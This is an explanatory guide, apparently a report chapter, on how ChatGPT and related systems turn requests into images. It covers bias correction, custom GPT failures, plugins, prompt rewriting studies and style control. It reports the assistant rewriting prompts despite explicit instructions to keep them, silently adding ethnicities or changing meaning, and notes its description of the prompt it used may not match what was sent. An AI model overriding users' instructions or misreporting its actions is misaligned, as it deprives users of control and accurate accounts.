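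The loss could have occurred at several steps. The language model may sometimes have skipped the code, misread the table or left the tone out of the image prompt. DALL-E 3 may have drawn lighter skin than the prompt described. The table's wording may also not have matched the raters' scale, since it described both 4 and 5 as "medium" and distinguished them only by number. The published results cover only the finished pictures, not the numbers the code drew or the image prompts, so these explanations can't be told apart. Saving the numbers and prompts along with the pictures would help a builder repeating the experiment to distinguish them.

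The experiment shows that a configuration can correct much of a bias in an image model without retraining, but not that the correction was complete. The result is also specific to DALL-E 3 as it was in 2024, and OpenAI has since withdrawn the model. The target came from a 2012 survey that may underrepresent groups with low voter turnout.

### When the language model changes underneath

A builder controls the configuration but not the system that runs it. Around 9 June 2026, image generation stopped working in many custom GPTs whose builders had changed nothing. In *Image Generation broken in all our custom GPTs*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a team that makes animation storyboards reported that their GPTs returned a file path as text instead of the picture, or replied that the image tool was not available. The team noticed that the problem began when custom GPTs got a new default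 language model.

The team first looked for a fault in their settings. They tried one GPT with all four tools switched on, then with only image generation, and it failed both times. Adding an instruction to show the picture instead of printing the path helped about half the time. Another builder made a GPT with a single instruction, to create an image when the user asks for one, and requested a red ball on a white table. The GPT failed every time, although the same request worked in an ordinary ChatGPT conversation on the same account.

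Other people in the thread had no trouble, and one got the red ball in every custom GPT they tried. The difference seems to have been which language model each person had selected. Failures occurred mostly with Thinking, the option that reasons for longer before answering, while Instant, the faster option, usually produced the picture. One participant who made about 150 images a day said at least 135 failed and only switching to Instant helped. A reply that appears to come from OpenAI staff described this as a known issue in some custom GPTs, suggested Instant as a temporary workaround and gave no date for a fix.

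People post in such threads because something has broken, so we can't use the thread to estimate what share of custom GPTs failed. But the red-ball test makes a badly written configuration an unlikely cause, since that GPT had almost no configuration.

Builders had few ways to protect their users. They can recommend a language model, but OpenAI lets users switch to another if their account offers one. Builders also can't read users' conversations with their GPTs, so a GPT can fail without the builder finding out. One forum participant suggested pasting the GPT's instructions into an ordinary chat and asking ChatGPT to follow them. This can work because the instructions are only text, but it doesn't help people who use a GPT someone else built.

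### Skills and plugins

OpenAI is replacing custom GPTs with plugins. The standard retirement date for custom GPTs in its Enterprise schedule is 11 December 2026, but other accounts may have a different date. A plugin is a package that can contain skills, connections to outside apps or both (OpenAI, *Plugins in ChatGPT*). A skill is a reusable workflow for a particular kind of task and can include instructions, examples and code (OpenAI, *Skills in ChatGPT*).

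A custom GPT, such as the teacher's worksheet GPT, applies its saved instructions to every message, while an installed skill or plugin adds its instructions to the context when ChatGPT selects it as relevant. If the teacher asks for "a maple leaf" without mentioning a worksheet, ChatGPT may not use the skill's line-art rules and could produce a color photograph. The teacher can avoid this by typing @ and the plugin's name. ChatGPT can also use several skills at once, so a skill for line art might clash with one that adds the school's colors.

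Skills have an advantage over custom GPTs for procedures like the one in O'Malley and colleagues' experiment. Their custom GPT relied on the language model to follow a written request for a random draw. A skill can include a script, so the same code could make the draw and look up the tone every time. The language model would still have to run the script and copy the result into the image prompt, and the image model would still have to follow that prompt.

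According to OpenAI, migration can copy a GPT's published instructions and knowledge into a plugin, though access to migration depends on the account or workspace. The GPT editor saves changes as a draft until the builder selects Update. Anyone with unfinished changes should probably publish them before migrating, since the original GPT then becomes read-only. Pickaxe, a competing vendor, describes the planned migration as turning the instructions into a skill and bringing connected apps along. Builders have to separately rebuild custom actions, the connections they set up to outside systems. A builder whose GPT gets product details through an action would therefore need to replace that action before the GPT's images could use those details.

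New plugins in a workspace start out private, so a teacher who has given colleagues a link to the worksheet GPT will also need to share the plugin with them. Each recipient then has to install it before using it, unless an administrator installs it for everyone. OpenAI offers skills to eligible Business, Enterprise, Healthcare and Edu users. People on every plan can browse the plugin directory, though they may not be able to install every plugin in it.

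OpenAI does not list image generation among the parts of a plugin, so a migrated image GPT will presumably use the image tool in ordinary ChatGPT. That could make it more dependable, since ordinary chats kept producing pictures during the June failures. But ordinary chats can use saved memory and personal custom instructions, which custom GPTs ignore. Two colleagues using the same worksheet plugin might get leaves drawn in different styles because of settings the builder can't see. Until the old GPT shuts down, its builder can check for this by sending the same ten requests to both versions from more than one account and comparing the pictures.

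## How the assistant rewrites a request before the image is made

Assistants rewrite prompts partly because people write short requests. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports that image models expect detailed prompts but users rarely write them. A language model can add the missing details so they aren't left to the image model.

### What a rewrite adds

OpenAI's developer documentation gives the example of a request for a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". In the rewritten prompt, one sentence makes clear that the otter is wearing the scarf. Another describes both animals as "cute and friendly" and specifies a "warm, heartwarming style".

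The sentence about the scarf settles an ambiguity, since the cat could have been the one wearing it. The sentence about style adds something the user didn't ask for. Someone making a greeting card would probably like the addition, but someone illustrating a field guide would not, and might not know why the otter looks so sweet.

Developers can see how their request was rewritten. The Responses API puts a language model in front of the image model and returns the image prompt in a field called `revised_prompt`. OpenAI's *Image generation* explains that a program can also call the image model directly through the Image API. The reference page for that API, OpenAI's *Images*, lists the revised prompt as an optional field, so developers who call the model directly should also check whether their prompt changed.

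ChatGPT users have less information about the rewritten prompt. They can ask the assistant what prompt it used, but the answer is new text from the language model and may not match what the image model received. The prompt-sharing feature in Images 2.5 may not show it either, because OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* doesn't specify whether a shared prompt contains the user's words or the prompt sent to the image model.

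According to OpenAI, the model also chooses by default whether to draw a new picture or edit one already in the conversation. If the biology teacher writes "now a wider leaf", the result could be a stretched version of the last leaf or a different leaf altogether. A developer can force either with a setting.

### Planning before drawing

Newer image models also plan the image. ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026, introduced a thinking mode that can reason about a request, search the web and make several images from one prompt, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026). The Next Web reported that the model plans the composition and works out how objects relate in space before it draws. Because the model can search the web, a teacher who asks for a poster of this month's moon phases might get the correct dates without supplying them.

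Developers can use GPT-Image-2.6's complexity setting, which defaults to high, to adjust how much the model plans. OpenAI recommends high complexity for prompts that leave design decisions open. The setting may make little visible difference when the prompt already fixes the layout, text and style, and OpenAI suggests starting with low for a small edit. GPT-Image-2.6 doesn't support the API option for summarizing a model's reasoning, so developers can't use that option to see the plan. OpenAI describes rewriting and planning separately, and it is unclear which step does what.

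For Images 2.5, OpenAI also had a language model refuse requests that broke its policies before they reached the image model. A second model checked the input text and pictures, then the finished image. When OpenAI tested GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst on prompts designed to produce forbidden images, the system blocked 21.9 percent of them, and 1.09 percent produced unsafe images. The other 77.0 percent produced safe images, so the request was often softened somewhere between the prompt and the image. OpenAI does not report whether the prompts were rewritten or the image model drew something milder.

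### An experiment with and without rewriting

The best evidence on how rewriting affects a person's control comes from Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*. In December 2023 they recruited 2,059 fluent English speakers in the United States through Prolific, a site for finding paid study participants. Each person had 25 minutes to match a target picture as closely as possible by writing prompts, with at least ten attempts. Everyone who finished earned $4, and the top 20 percent earned another $8.

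The researchers assigned each person at random to one of 15 target images and one of three systems, which made 45 combinations. Five of the targets came from business and marketing, five from graphic design and five from architectural photography. The systems were:

- DALL-E 2, which used the prompt directly.
- DALL-E 3 with OpenAI's usual rewriting by GPT-4.
- DALL-E 3 with a hidden instruction, placed before each prompt, telling GPT-4 to use the text as it was.

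Participants did not know which system they were using or that a language model might change their words. They saw each result next to the target, and the system kept no memory of earlier prompts.

After excluding people who made too few attempts, kept repeating the same prompt or skipped the final survey, the researchers had 1,893 participants and 18,560 prompts. They generated ten images from each prompt to even out the randomness, then measured how close each image was to the target using CLIP, which is also Stable Diffusion's text encoder. CLIP turns images into vectors, and similar images have vectors that point in similar directions. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A second measure, designed to match human judgments of similarity more closely, gave consistent results.

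The people whose DALL-E 3 prompts went through nearly unchanged scored 0.0164 higher than the DALL-E 2 group, a modest gain of about a fifth of a standard deviation. They wrote prompts that were 24 percent longer and more often built on their previous attempt. Nouns and adjectives made up about the same share of the words in both groups, so the extra length was probably description rather than padding.

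Jahani and colleagues ran each group's prompts through both models to find out how much of the gain came from the longer prompts. The table shows the change in similarity compared with DALL-E 2 with the prompts people had written for it.

| Prompts written by | Drawn by DALL-E 2 | Drawn by DALL-E 3, nearly unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| People using DALL-E 2 | Baseline | +0.0084 |
| People using DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 (not significant) | +0.0164 |

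Giving the old prompts to DALL-E 3 produced 51 percent of the gain. The other 49 percent came from people changing how they wrote once they saw what the new model could do. The evidence for the second part is weaker (p = .024) because it comes from comparing prompts by different people.

The even split depends on counting the model change first and the prompt change second. In the reverse order, the new prompts would have added 0.0020 and the new model 0.0144, so the model would account for 88 percent of the gain. DALL-E 2 apparently couldn't make much use of the extra detail. The 51–49 split is the right one for estimating what people lose if they upgrade the model but keep their old prompts, which is about half the benefit.

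It was not obvious beforehand that people would put more into their prompts for a better model. The researchers modeled the quality of the match as

*Q* = 1 − exp(−*θsx*)

where *θ* is the model's capacity, *s* is the person's skill and *x* is the effort they spend on the prompt. If each unit of effort costs *k*, the most worthwhile amount of effort is ln(*θs*/*k*) / (*θs*). The paper treats this amount as always rising with *θ*, but it rises only while *θs* is less than about 2.7 times *k*. With *s* = 1 and *k* = 0.01, doubling *θ* from 0.5 to 1 lowers it from 7.8 units to 4.6, because a better model needs less help. So the finding that people wrote more comes from the experiment and not from the formula.

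The upgrade to DALL-E 3 helped weaker performers more than stronger ones. There was no clear difference in how much the two groups gained from rewording, so weaker performers benefited from it too.

### What rewriting did to the gain

People who used DALL-E 3 with the usual rewriting did only 0.0069 better than the DALL-E 2 group, compared with 0.0164 better without rewriting. Rewriting therefore removed 58 percent of the gain (the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 40 to 76 percent). When the researchers read the rewritten prompts, they found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or slightly changed the meaning.

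The task helps explain the loss, because the participants could see the target while GPT-4 had only their prompts. One target showed a woman in a surgical mask and black gloves holding a red basket of groceries. If GPT-4 had added a crowded supermarket that was not in the photo, the picture might have been livelier but a worse match.

Rewriting may also have made it harder for people to learn how their wording affects the image. Someone who adds "black gloves" and gets a different background may conclude that the new words caused the change, when it happened because GPT-4 rewrote the prompt differently. The 58 percent could include this effect as well as the direct damage to each picture.

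GPT-4 still changed 59 percent of the prompts in the group with the hidden instruction, though usually by less. On a similarity scale where 100 means identical text, the original and final prompts averaged 77 with the instruction and 44 without it. The experiment therefore compares light rewriting with heavy rewriting, and a group with no rewriting might have done better still. The figures apply to GPT-4 and DALL-E 3 in December 2023, a combination OpenAI no longer offers.

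### Asking the language model to leave a prompt alone

Jahani and colleagues adapted their hidden instruction from one that OpenAI recommended to developers. *Human asymmetries in AI art* (Marklová and Delucchi Danhier, 2025) used a version much closer to OpenAI's, with capital letters for emphasis, but the system still frequently changed the prompts.

They were studying where figures stand in a picture. People who read from left to right tend to draw whoever performs an action on the left. To see whether image models do the same, the researchers wrote ten pairs of sentences, such as "The cat is chasing the mouse" and "The mouse is chased by the cat". They had DALL-E 3 and FLUX.1-dev draw each sentence 100 times as a simple sketch, for 4,000 pictures in all. FLUX.1-dev showed no visible sign of rewriting, but the text that came back with the DALL-E 3 pictures showed several kinds of change:

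- "The doctor is examining the patient" became "The South Asian female doctor is examining the Middle Eastern male patient".
- "The girl is pushed by the boy" once came back with a Hispanic boy pushing a Caucasian girl, which also turned a passive sentence into an active one.
- "The prince is greeting the princess" once grew into a 78-word paragraph that asked for "profound reverence and courtesy" and "soft, fluid lines".

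The researchers replaced the characters in a pair of sentences about a clown entertaining a queen with a puppy and a kitten for DALL-E 3, because the originals often triggered policy refusals and the assistant had rewritten the clown as "a humorous entertainer" and the queen as "a non-descript public figure".

Marklová and Delucchi Danhier replaced 38 images because the rewrite had substantially changed the sentence. They report this as 38 out of 4,000, but DALL-E 3 made only half of the images, so its rate was about 2 percent. That rate leaves out rewrites that only added ethnicities or genders. These additions were so common for some sentences that the researchers kept the images as long as the rewrite preserved the sentence structure.

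Changing a sentence from passive to active can change the likely layout of the image, even when the meaning stays the same. In pictures with a clear left and right, DALL-E 3 put the figure performing the action on the right 71 percent of the time for passive sentences and 46 percent of the time for active ones. Someone who wants the cat on the right, facing a caption, could get it on the left because of a change in grammar they never saw.

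The added ethnicities were probably meant to offset image models' tendency to draw a narrow range of people. They did not always work. O'Malley and colleagues' psoriasis pictures from DALL-E 3 showed almost only light skin, either because the rewriter rarely added ethnicity to that medical prompt or because the image model didn't follow the additions.

This makes studies of bias harder to interpret. In March and April 2024, for *What does an AI-generated “cancer survivor” look like?* (2025), Senft Everson, Gaysynsky and colleagues asked DALL-E 3, through ChatGPT, and Stable Diffusion for 40 pictures each of a cancer survivor and a cancer patient. They told ChatGPT "do not make any modifications or additions to the prompt". Coders perceived 80 percent of the survivors and 91 percent of the patients as White. If ChatGPT followed the instruction, the DALL-E 3 pictures show what the image model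 drew when the prompt didn't mention ethnicity, and ordinary users who typed the same words might have seen a wider range of people. If it often didn't, as happened through the API, some of the variety in the study's pictures came from the language model. The study's main results combine the two image generators, so they don't show which happened.

### Training a rewriter on its mistakes

Rewriting can also improve a picture, for example when the prompt isn't in English. Marklová and Delucchi Danhier found that DALL-E 3's system translated German and Hebrew prompts into English before drawing. FLUX.1-dev received the German prompts untranslated, and when they asked it for a cat chasing a mouse, it often drew only a cat, two cats, or a cat with a dog.

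Developers can also train a rewriter to avoid the most damaging additions. Liu and colleagues argue that ordinary rewriters go wrong because they work only with text, and a sentence can read well while describing something that makes no visual sense. Asked to expand "a glass of water turned upside down", for instance, a rewriter might describe the water hanging in midair. Their system, FaithRewriter, learned from mistakes of this kind. They built its training examples in four steps:

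1. A language model rewrote a prompt, and an image model drew the result.
2. A model that can read pictures compared the drawing with the original prompt, identified what had gone wrong and traced the error to particular words. If nothing had clearly gone wrong, the researchers dropped the example.
3. The same model corrected the prompt, and the image model drew it again.
4. A judge model checked that the new picture fixed the error, kept everything in the original request and introduced no new errors. The researchers kept only examples that passed all three checks.

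FaithRewriter is a small language model trained to write prompts like the corrected ones and to prefer them to the faulty ones. Both versions were long and detailed, so the model couldn't succeed just by writing more. It needs pictures only for training. In use, it rewrites the text once before any image exists, unlike systems that inspect each picture and try again.

The table gives scores out of 100 for pictures made by the image model Qwen-Image. FaithT2I is the researchers' own test, and its scores here are averages from three AI judges, with Qwen3-8B as the rewriter. The other three tests are public benchmarks.

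| Prompt sent to the image model | FaithT2I | SpatialGenEval | DPG-Bench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.3 | 63.1 | 88.3 | 87 |
| Rewritten with no special training | 64.0 | 64.6 | 88.7 | 87 |
| Rewritten after training on ordinary rewrites | 71.3 | 66.2 | 89.2 | 88 |
| Rewritten by FaithRewriter | 75.8 | 70.8 | 90.3 | 89 |

FaithRewriter did best on all four benchmarks, but its gains varied widely. The largest was 13.5 points on FaithT2I, which favors FaithRewriter because it tests the same six kinds of error that the training targeted, such as wrong counts and objects in impossible positions. On SpatialGenEval, which asks for complicated arrangements, the gain was 7.7 points, mostly from harder skills such as drawing one object partly hidden behind another, where the score rose from 38 to 53. The gain was only about 2 points on DPG-Bench and GenEval, where the original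 prompts already did well.

A language model that writes fluent descriptions may still be poor at rewriting prompts. Without special training, Qwen3-8B's rewrites helped little, and Llama 3.1 8B's lowered the average FaithT2I score from 62.3 to 57.9.

The FaithT2I prompts already contained many specific requirements, so an exact request doesn't necessarily make rewriting harmful. But because the judges checked only what was in the prompt, FaithRewriter could specify where each object goes without guessing what the user wanted. In the experiment by Jahani and colleagues, success was measured against a picture that GPT-4 never saw, so any detail it added was a guess.

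### Vague requests and exact ones

If an assistant has already written a detailed prompt, a second rewrite can interfere with it. *AtelierEval* (2026), a benchmark that Hanjun Luo and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML, tests the prompt writer instead of the image model. It compared eight language models with 48 people, half of them novices. The 360 tasks were split equally among loose briefs that left much to the writer, lists of strict requirements, and pictures to reproduce. Each writer had one try per task and didn't see the result.

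Four image models with different amounts of built-in rewriting then generated the images, and an AI judge scored them. The judge's quality ratings correlated at 0.81 with those of human experts, close to the 0.83 between the experts, and its checks of fixed requirements were 95.5 percent accurate.

Prompt writers ranked consistently across the four image models, so skill at writing prompts seems to carry over between models. Built-in rewriting narrowed the differences in how good the pictures looked, which mostly helps people who write weak prompts. But in several settings the rewriting clashed with prompts that another language model had already reasoned out, and the pictures met fewer of the stated requirements. People who ask one assistant to draft a careful prompt and then paste it into ChatGPT could have this problem.

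The tasks that involved reproducing a picture avoided such clashes, which seems at odds with what Jahani and colleagues found, but the setups differed. In *AtelierEval*, the clashes involved prompts written by language models, which could look at the target picture and describe it fully in one attempt. Jahani's participants worked by trial and error with DALL-E 3. A full description leaves a rewriter less to invent, and newer rewriters may also follow the text more closely.

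Small risks add up in a rewrite, as they do in a long prompt. If a rewrite adds three details and each independently has an 80 percent chance of being acceptable to the user, all three will be acceptable only about 51 percent of the time. If the teacher just wants a leaf for a worksheet, nearly any detail will do, so the rewrite gives a fuller picture with little risk. But if the leaf has to match a specimen on the teacher's desk, each added detail could be wrong.

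For the worksheet leaf, the teacher can type a few words and let the language model fill in the details. For the specimen, they should describe everything that matters, including what to leave out ("a bur oak leaf with seven lobes, no veins, no shadow"). Asking the assistant to use the words exactly is worth trying, since a similar instruction reduced the changes for Jahani's participants, but it is not reliable. The teacher can also ask to see the image prompt and correct it before the drawing starts. That helps only if the language model then sends the approved text. The patient who tried VIVI approved a summary and still got a picture far from what he wanted.

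Developers can check more reliably by comparing the returned `revised_prompt` with the request. Their program can discard the picture before anyone looks at it if "seven lobes" is missing, but someone still has to count the lobes when the phrase is there.

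## Steering visual style

A picture's style is whatever could stay the same while the subject changes, such as the medium, line weight, colors, texture and light. Almost anything can serve as a style for an image model. The University of Sydney's *ChatGPT's Studio Ghibli style images show its creative power* (2025) calls these systems "style engines" and suggests asking for an armchair in the style of a cat. The biology teacher needs forty leaves in the same style, which is harder to check than the number of lobes on each leaf.

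### The default look

When a prompt doesn't mention style, the picture often comes out polished and dramatic. DALL-E 3's API had a "vivid" setting, which OpenAI said leaned toward hyper-real and dramatic images, and a "natural" one. GPT-Image-2.6 has no such setting, so users have to ask for a plainer look in the prompt.

The sample prompts in OpenAI's guide to that model suggest which default styles those words may have to overcome. One is for an image of a woman fleeing a bear at a campsite, with no cinematic lighting, dramatic color grading or stylized composition. Another is for a business slide without clip art, stock photography, gradients or shadows. The guide doesn't show images made without these exclusions, so we can't tell how much they help.

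The default look probably comes from the training pictures and the developer's later tuning, and strong guidance makes pictures even more typical. The language model can add to this look, as it did when it made the otter in the scarf cute. If a style instruction covers only some features, the generator uses its defaults for the rest, so "watercolor" can produce a watercolor with movie-poster lighting.

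The default style also changes between models. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), that version produces more natural lighting and richer textures. A teacher who had added "flat, even light" to tone down an older model's lighting might find that the same words make a newer model's pictures look dull.

### Names, descriptions and templates

The ways of replacing the default look differ mainly in what reaches the image model.

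| Method | What the image model receives | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a style | A short label, such as "Art Nouveau" | The label brings unwanted motifs, or the assistant refuses it |
| Describing visible features | A list, such as "thin black outline, flat green" | Anything missing from the list varies |
| Reusing a template | The same sentence with a new object in the slot | The wording suits some objects badly, or a rewrite changes it |
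| Saving it in a configuration | Whatever the language model carries over from the saved rules | The language model drops or varies a rule |
| Supplying a reference image | The picture itself, or only a description of it in older systems | The subject comes along with the style, or fine details get lost |

Naming a style takes the least effort because captions in the training data have already linked the name to pictures. "Art Nouveau" stands for dozens of features that the prompt doesn't have to list. In Engadget's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is better at rendering non-Latin text*, a reviewer previewing the model in April 2026 asked for a tortoiseshell cat in the pixel art of the third generation of Pokémon games and got one. A prompt can also name styles for separate parts of a picture. One of OpenAI's examples for GPT-Image-1.5 redraws one man in a photo as retro anime, turns the dog into a plush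 toy, and leaves the second man unchanged.

There is little evidence on how much an artist's name adds to a prompt. Ayten, Wang and Snoep (2024), in *Surrealistic-like Image Generation with Vision-Language Models*, had ChatGPT write 15-word prompts for surrealist pictures based on realist paintings, with and without the original painter's name. A panel of 18 art students and recent graduates judged how surrealist the results looked. With DALL-E 2, the name made little difference, but the name of a realist such as Gari Melchers wouldn't make a picture look more surrealist. ChatGPT may also have left the name out of some prompts. The study can't show how much a name helps when someone wants a picture that looks like that artist's work.

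Describing a style's features avoids the question of what its name means to the model. *The dndGPT Case Study for You and Me!*, a post on OpenAI's forum about a custom GPT for Dungeons & Dragons players, reports that DALL-E kept a stable look when every prompt asked for a "nearly photorealistic, rich colored pencil style". Plain comparisons worked better than descriptions of mood. For a golem made of bone, the most useful description was that it looked vaguely like an American football player in pads without a helmet.

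Image generators can also render descriptions too literally. The same builder wanted the golem to look molten and found that using "lava lamp" more than twice put actual lava lamps in the picture.

A template keeps the description fixed and leaves a slot for the subject. Safadi, Zayegh and Hawoot (2024), in *Advancing Innovation in Medical Presentations*, recommend one for lecture slides that asks for a picture in the style of a Pixar film, with a single dark teal object against light pink and a slot for the object's name. Using Microsoft's free Image Creator, they filled the slot with a hospital bed, a medication package, a monitor and a table of medical instruments. They report that the four pictures share a style and palette, but they didn't score how well the pictures match. Their caption describes the fourth picture as a thermometer, so either the caption is wrong or the generator kept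 the style but drew the wrong subject.

The teacher's template could be "a thin black outline of a [species] leaf, no shading, white background". That works for an oak, but pine needles might come out as a tangle of lines. In ChatGPT, the language model may also reword the fixed part of the template. A program that fills in the species and calls the image model directly gives the teacher more control over the wording.

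ChatGPT's own templates, such as "Poster" and "Merch", fix the format and let the user add a style. Users on a phone can also share a prompt as a template link, according to OpenAI's *Image generation in ChatGPT*. A colleague who opens the teacher's link gets the same prompt without the same starting picture.

### How a saved style becomes an image prompt

The Scottish Graduate School of Social Science (SGSSS) published the full instructions of a custom GPT that makes pictures for PowerPoint slides in the Glasgow Style, a Scottish relative of Art Nouveau from around 1900. According to SGSSS's *Spook School Slides*, the aim was "a modicum of stylistic consistency". The instructions combine several of the methods above, naming a movement, its influences and artists such as Charles Rennie Mackintosh and Margaret MacDonald. Unless the user says otherwise, every image prompt should also specify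 a hand-drawn look with clean, bold inked lines, a limited watercolor palette, a simple subject and little or no background.

Suppose a lecturer types "interviewing people about loneliness". The language model might write:

> Hand-drawn illustration of two people talking across a small table, one of them taking notes. Clean, bold inked lines and a limited watercolor palette of sage green, dusty rose and cream. Tall, slender figures with a single stylized rose above the table, in the Glasgow Style. Plain background, no text.

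| Words in the image prompt | Where they come from |
|---|---|
| Hand-drawn; clean, bold inked lines; limited watercolor palette; plain background | The saved defaults, almost word for word |
| No text | A saved rule to leave out lettering, even where the style usually has it |
| Two people, a small table, taking notes | The language model's idea of the lecturer's topic |
| Sage green, dusty rose and cream | The language model's choice, since the rule limits the palette without naming colors |
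| Tall, slender figures and a stylized rose | What the language model associates with the named movement and artists |

The first two rows should stay much the same from slide to slide, but the colors probably won't. A later prompt could specify "muted purple and gray" without breaking any of the rules, and the two slides would look like they came from different lectures. Naming three colors in the instructions would fix that.

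The list of artists also leaves room for variation. It includes the Glasgow Boys, who mostly painted realistic scenes, and the contemporary artist Alasdair Gray, whose work looks quite different. A prompt that draws on either follows the instructions.

The descriptive detail made the pictures more consistent, but the builder complained that it also left ChatGPT "obsessing over 'Celtic'". The word appears only once in the instructions, as part of "Celtic Revival" in a list of influences. The name of a movement refers to its typical motifs as well as its line and color, so "Celtic" presumably brought in motifs unrelated to the slide. A builder with this problem could replace the word with a description of the intended visual features, such as long interlacing curves.

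The GPT responds to most requests by making the picture immediately, but if the message starts with "help", it usually discusses colors, background and influences first.

### Why a matching set drifts apart

ChatGPT normally makes each picture in a separate run with its own random choices. Two pictures share only the instructions, unless an earlier picture is in the conversation and the model uses it.

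Take one feature of style that a person could measure, such as the thickness of the outline, and call it *s*. With *t* for the image prompt, as before, the variation in *s* across a set splits into two parts:

Var(*s*) = Var(E[*s* | *t*]) + E[Var(*s* | *t*)]

The first part is the variation between image prompts, and the second is the variation among pictures made from the same prompt. Suppose half of the teacher's image prompts include "fine lines" and give outlines averaging 2 pixels, while the other half include "bold lines" and give outlines averaging 6. If pictures from the same prompt vary with a standard deviation of 1 pixel, the first part is 4 and the second is 1, so the total variance is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.2 pixels.

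A saved rule that every image prompt must say "fine lines" removes the 4 but leaves the 1, because the image model still interprets "fine" a little differently each time. More exact wording may reduce the 1, but part of any style, such as the slight wobble of a pen, is hard to put into words.

The saved rule doesn't always reach the image prompt either. The Dungeons & Dragons builder usually had to repeat the colored-pencil instruction in the conversation for every image, although the GPT's instructions already contained it. *Visual Art Series #2* describes similar trouble for a student who used a custom GPT in 2024 to illustrate an invented island. The instructions covered the setting and the art style, but the GPT needed constant reminders and soon lost the detail in long conversations. Landscapes stayed fairly consistent, while the shading on the characters varied. These are two people's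 impressions of models that OpenAI has since withdrawn, but they agree.

Making several pictures together can reduce drift. According to heise online's *ChatGPT gets new image AI that thinks along and researches the web*, the thinking mode in Images 2.0 can make a series of up to eight pictures in one pass, with matching characters and objects. The teacher's forty leaves would still take five passes, and the look could shift between them. Safadi and colleagues suggest an older version of this method, asking for objects in a 2-by-2 or 3-by-3 grid, though it gives less control over each object.

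### What a reference image adds

A reference image can show details of a style that a written prompt leaves out. OpenAI advises users to describe the new subject separately from the style they want to borrow. Otherwise, the model may copy the reference image's subject as well as its style. In OpenAI's example, the user supplies a piece of pixel art and asks for a man riding a motorcycle in the same style on a white background.

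For a series of images, OpenAI suggests making one picture as a reference and repeating the important features in every later prompt. Its picture-book example starts with a watercolor of a young forest hero. The next prompt includes that picture but still asks for watercolor, the same green tunic and the same color palette, and adds "do not redesign the character". A phrase such as "same style as before" can work, but OpenAI recommends restating the critical points if the results drift.

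The forum account of the bone golem shows how much a single reference could help DALL-E, which generated images from text. The builder gave ChatGPT and Adobe's tools the original picture and asked them to recreate it. Both matched the colors and overall feel, but the details were far off. The builder finally got better results with a PDF that combined several views of the golem with written notes and examples of what to draw and what to avoid. The builder estimated that a user with this PDF could get a good golem in fewer than about seven prompts.

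The student with the island found that showing the GPT the picture it had just made helped the next one match. This works in the short run, but over a long series the pictures drift away from the first one. Suppose each new picture differs from its reference by a random step of the same size, in an independent direction. If each picture uses the previous one as its reference, the tenth comes after nine steps, and its typical distance from the first is √9, or 3, step lengths. If every picture uses the first one as its reference, the distance stays at one step length. The teacher would do better to keep one approved leaf and upload it every time.

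### Measuring how style travels from a reference

Style fidelity is how closely a picture matches the intended style, and style consistency is how closely the pictures in a set match each other in style. Forty leaves drawn in the same thick crayon are consistent, but their fidelity is low if the teacher wanted fine ink. General similarity scores, such as the CLIP score in the prompt-rewriting experiment, don't measure either cleanly because they also depend on the picture's subject.

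OpenAI says that Images 2.5 is better at reflecting visual styles and more likely to keep the requested visual direction as instructions become more specific, but it gives no figures. The best recent measurements come from an open-weight model, FLUX.2, and cover how a style transfers from a reference image to the output.

In FLUX.2, the tokens of the prompt, the reference image and the image being generated all pass through the same attention layers, so each can draw on the others. In *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation*, Ge, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) investigated whether the output copies the style directly from the reference or gets it through the prompt's tokens, which would absorb it first. The second route would be odd, since those tokens are meant to carry the user's words.

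For the style tests, they collected 18 drawn people and animals and paired each with a realistic counterpart. The instructions were meant to leave out the style, so that any style in the result had to come from the reference. They ran similar tests on color and on the identity of real people, and used three methods:

- They copied the prompt's tokens partway through an edit into a new run with an empty prompt and no reference, to see what those tokens alone would draw.
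- They blocked either the prompt's tokens or the output from attending to the reference, to see what went missing.
- They ran two edits with the same instruction but different references and copied the prompt's tokens from one to the other, to see what moved with them.

The AI model Claude Opus 4.7 gave each result a yes-or-no verdict. The figures are the share of cases in which the stated outcome occurred.

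| Outcome | Color | Style | Person's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tokens alone reproduce it | 100% | 91.8% | 0% |
| Lost when prompt tokens can't attend to the reference | 86.2% | 97.3% | 45.6% |
| Lost when the output can't attend to the reference | 13.4% | 16.4% | 76.7% |
| Moves to another picture with the prompt tokens | 92.0% | 87.6% | 0.7% |

Style and color therefore pass mostly through the prompt's tokens, while a particular face's identity mostly doesn't. This difference is clearer for style than for faces. Ge and colleagues write that blocking the prompt's tokens barely changes identity, but the judge found that identity was lost in 46 percent of those cases.

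The style was stored in the padding, the blank tokens that fill the rest of the fixed-length space for the prompt. Copying only the padding transferred the style 82.0 percent of the time, compared with 2.9 percent for copying only the instruction's own tokens. If a reference's style is also stored in the padding, a very long prompt might leave less room for it. The paper raises the possibility that padding length limits capacity but doesn't report a test with prompts of different lengths.

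The prompt's tokens may hold only the kind of thing that language can describe. If so, a style reference acts like a very good description that the user doesn't have to write. It can also conflict with the written prompt. In one test, the prompt asked for "a photograph of the capybara in this image" and the reference was a drawing, but the tokens carried the drawing's style.

These percentages don't show how closely the line weight or palette matched, because the verdicts were yes or no and the main contrast was between drawn and realistic pictures. A teacher could get a cartoon leaf from a cartoon reference every time and still not have a matching set. The results also apply only to FLUX.2, and OpenAI hasn't published enough about its current models to tell whether they work the same way.

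### Styles that OpenAI refuses

OpenAI's published rules on imitating artists have changed with its models. In October 2023, the software developer Willison (2023) posted the instructions that told ChatGPT how to write prompts for DALL-E 3. They banned the styles of artists whose last work was less than 100 years old, such as Picasso and Frida Kahlo, but allowed those of van Gogh and Klimt. ChatGPT had to replace a banned name with three adjectives, an art movement or era, and the artist's main medium. Picasso's name might have become "angular, fragmented, bold, Cubist, oil on canvas". Mackintosh was still painting in the 1920s, so the rule could also have applied to the Glasgow slides.

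OpenAI described a narrower rule when it released image generation in GPT-4o in March 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had added a refusal for attempts to make an image "in the style of a living artist" but permitted "broader studio styles". Picasso died in 1973, so this wording doesn't cover him.

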